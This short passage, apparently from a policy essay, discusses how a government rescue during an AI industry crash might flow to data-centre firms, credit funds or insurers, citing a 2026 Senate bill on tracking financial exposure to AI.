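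A government rescue might go to a company other than an AI developer. Much of the industry's debt sits with data-centre companies, special-purpose vehicles and the funds that lend to them. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026) describes a bill that would make a federal research office collect data on how much financial companies have at stake in AI. Bank supervisors in 2008 at least knew which institutions they were worried about. In an AI crash, Treasury might put its $20 billion into an insurer or a credit fund, which would keep money flowing to developers without binding them to any safety conditions.
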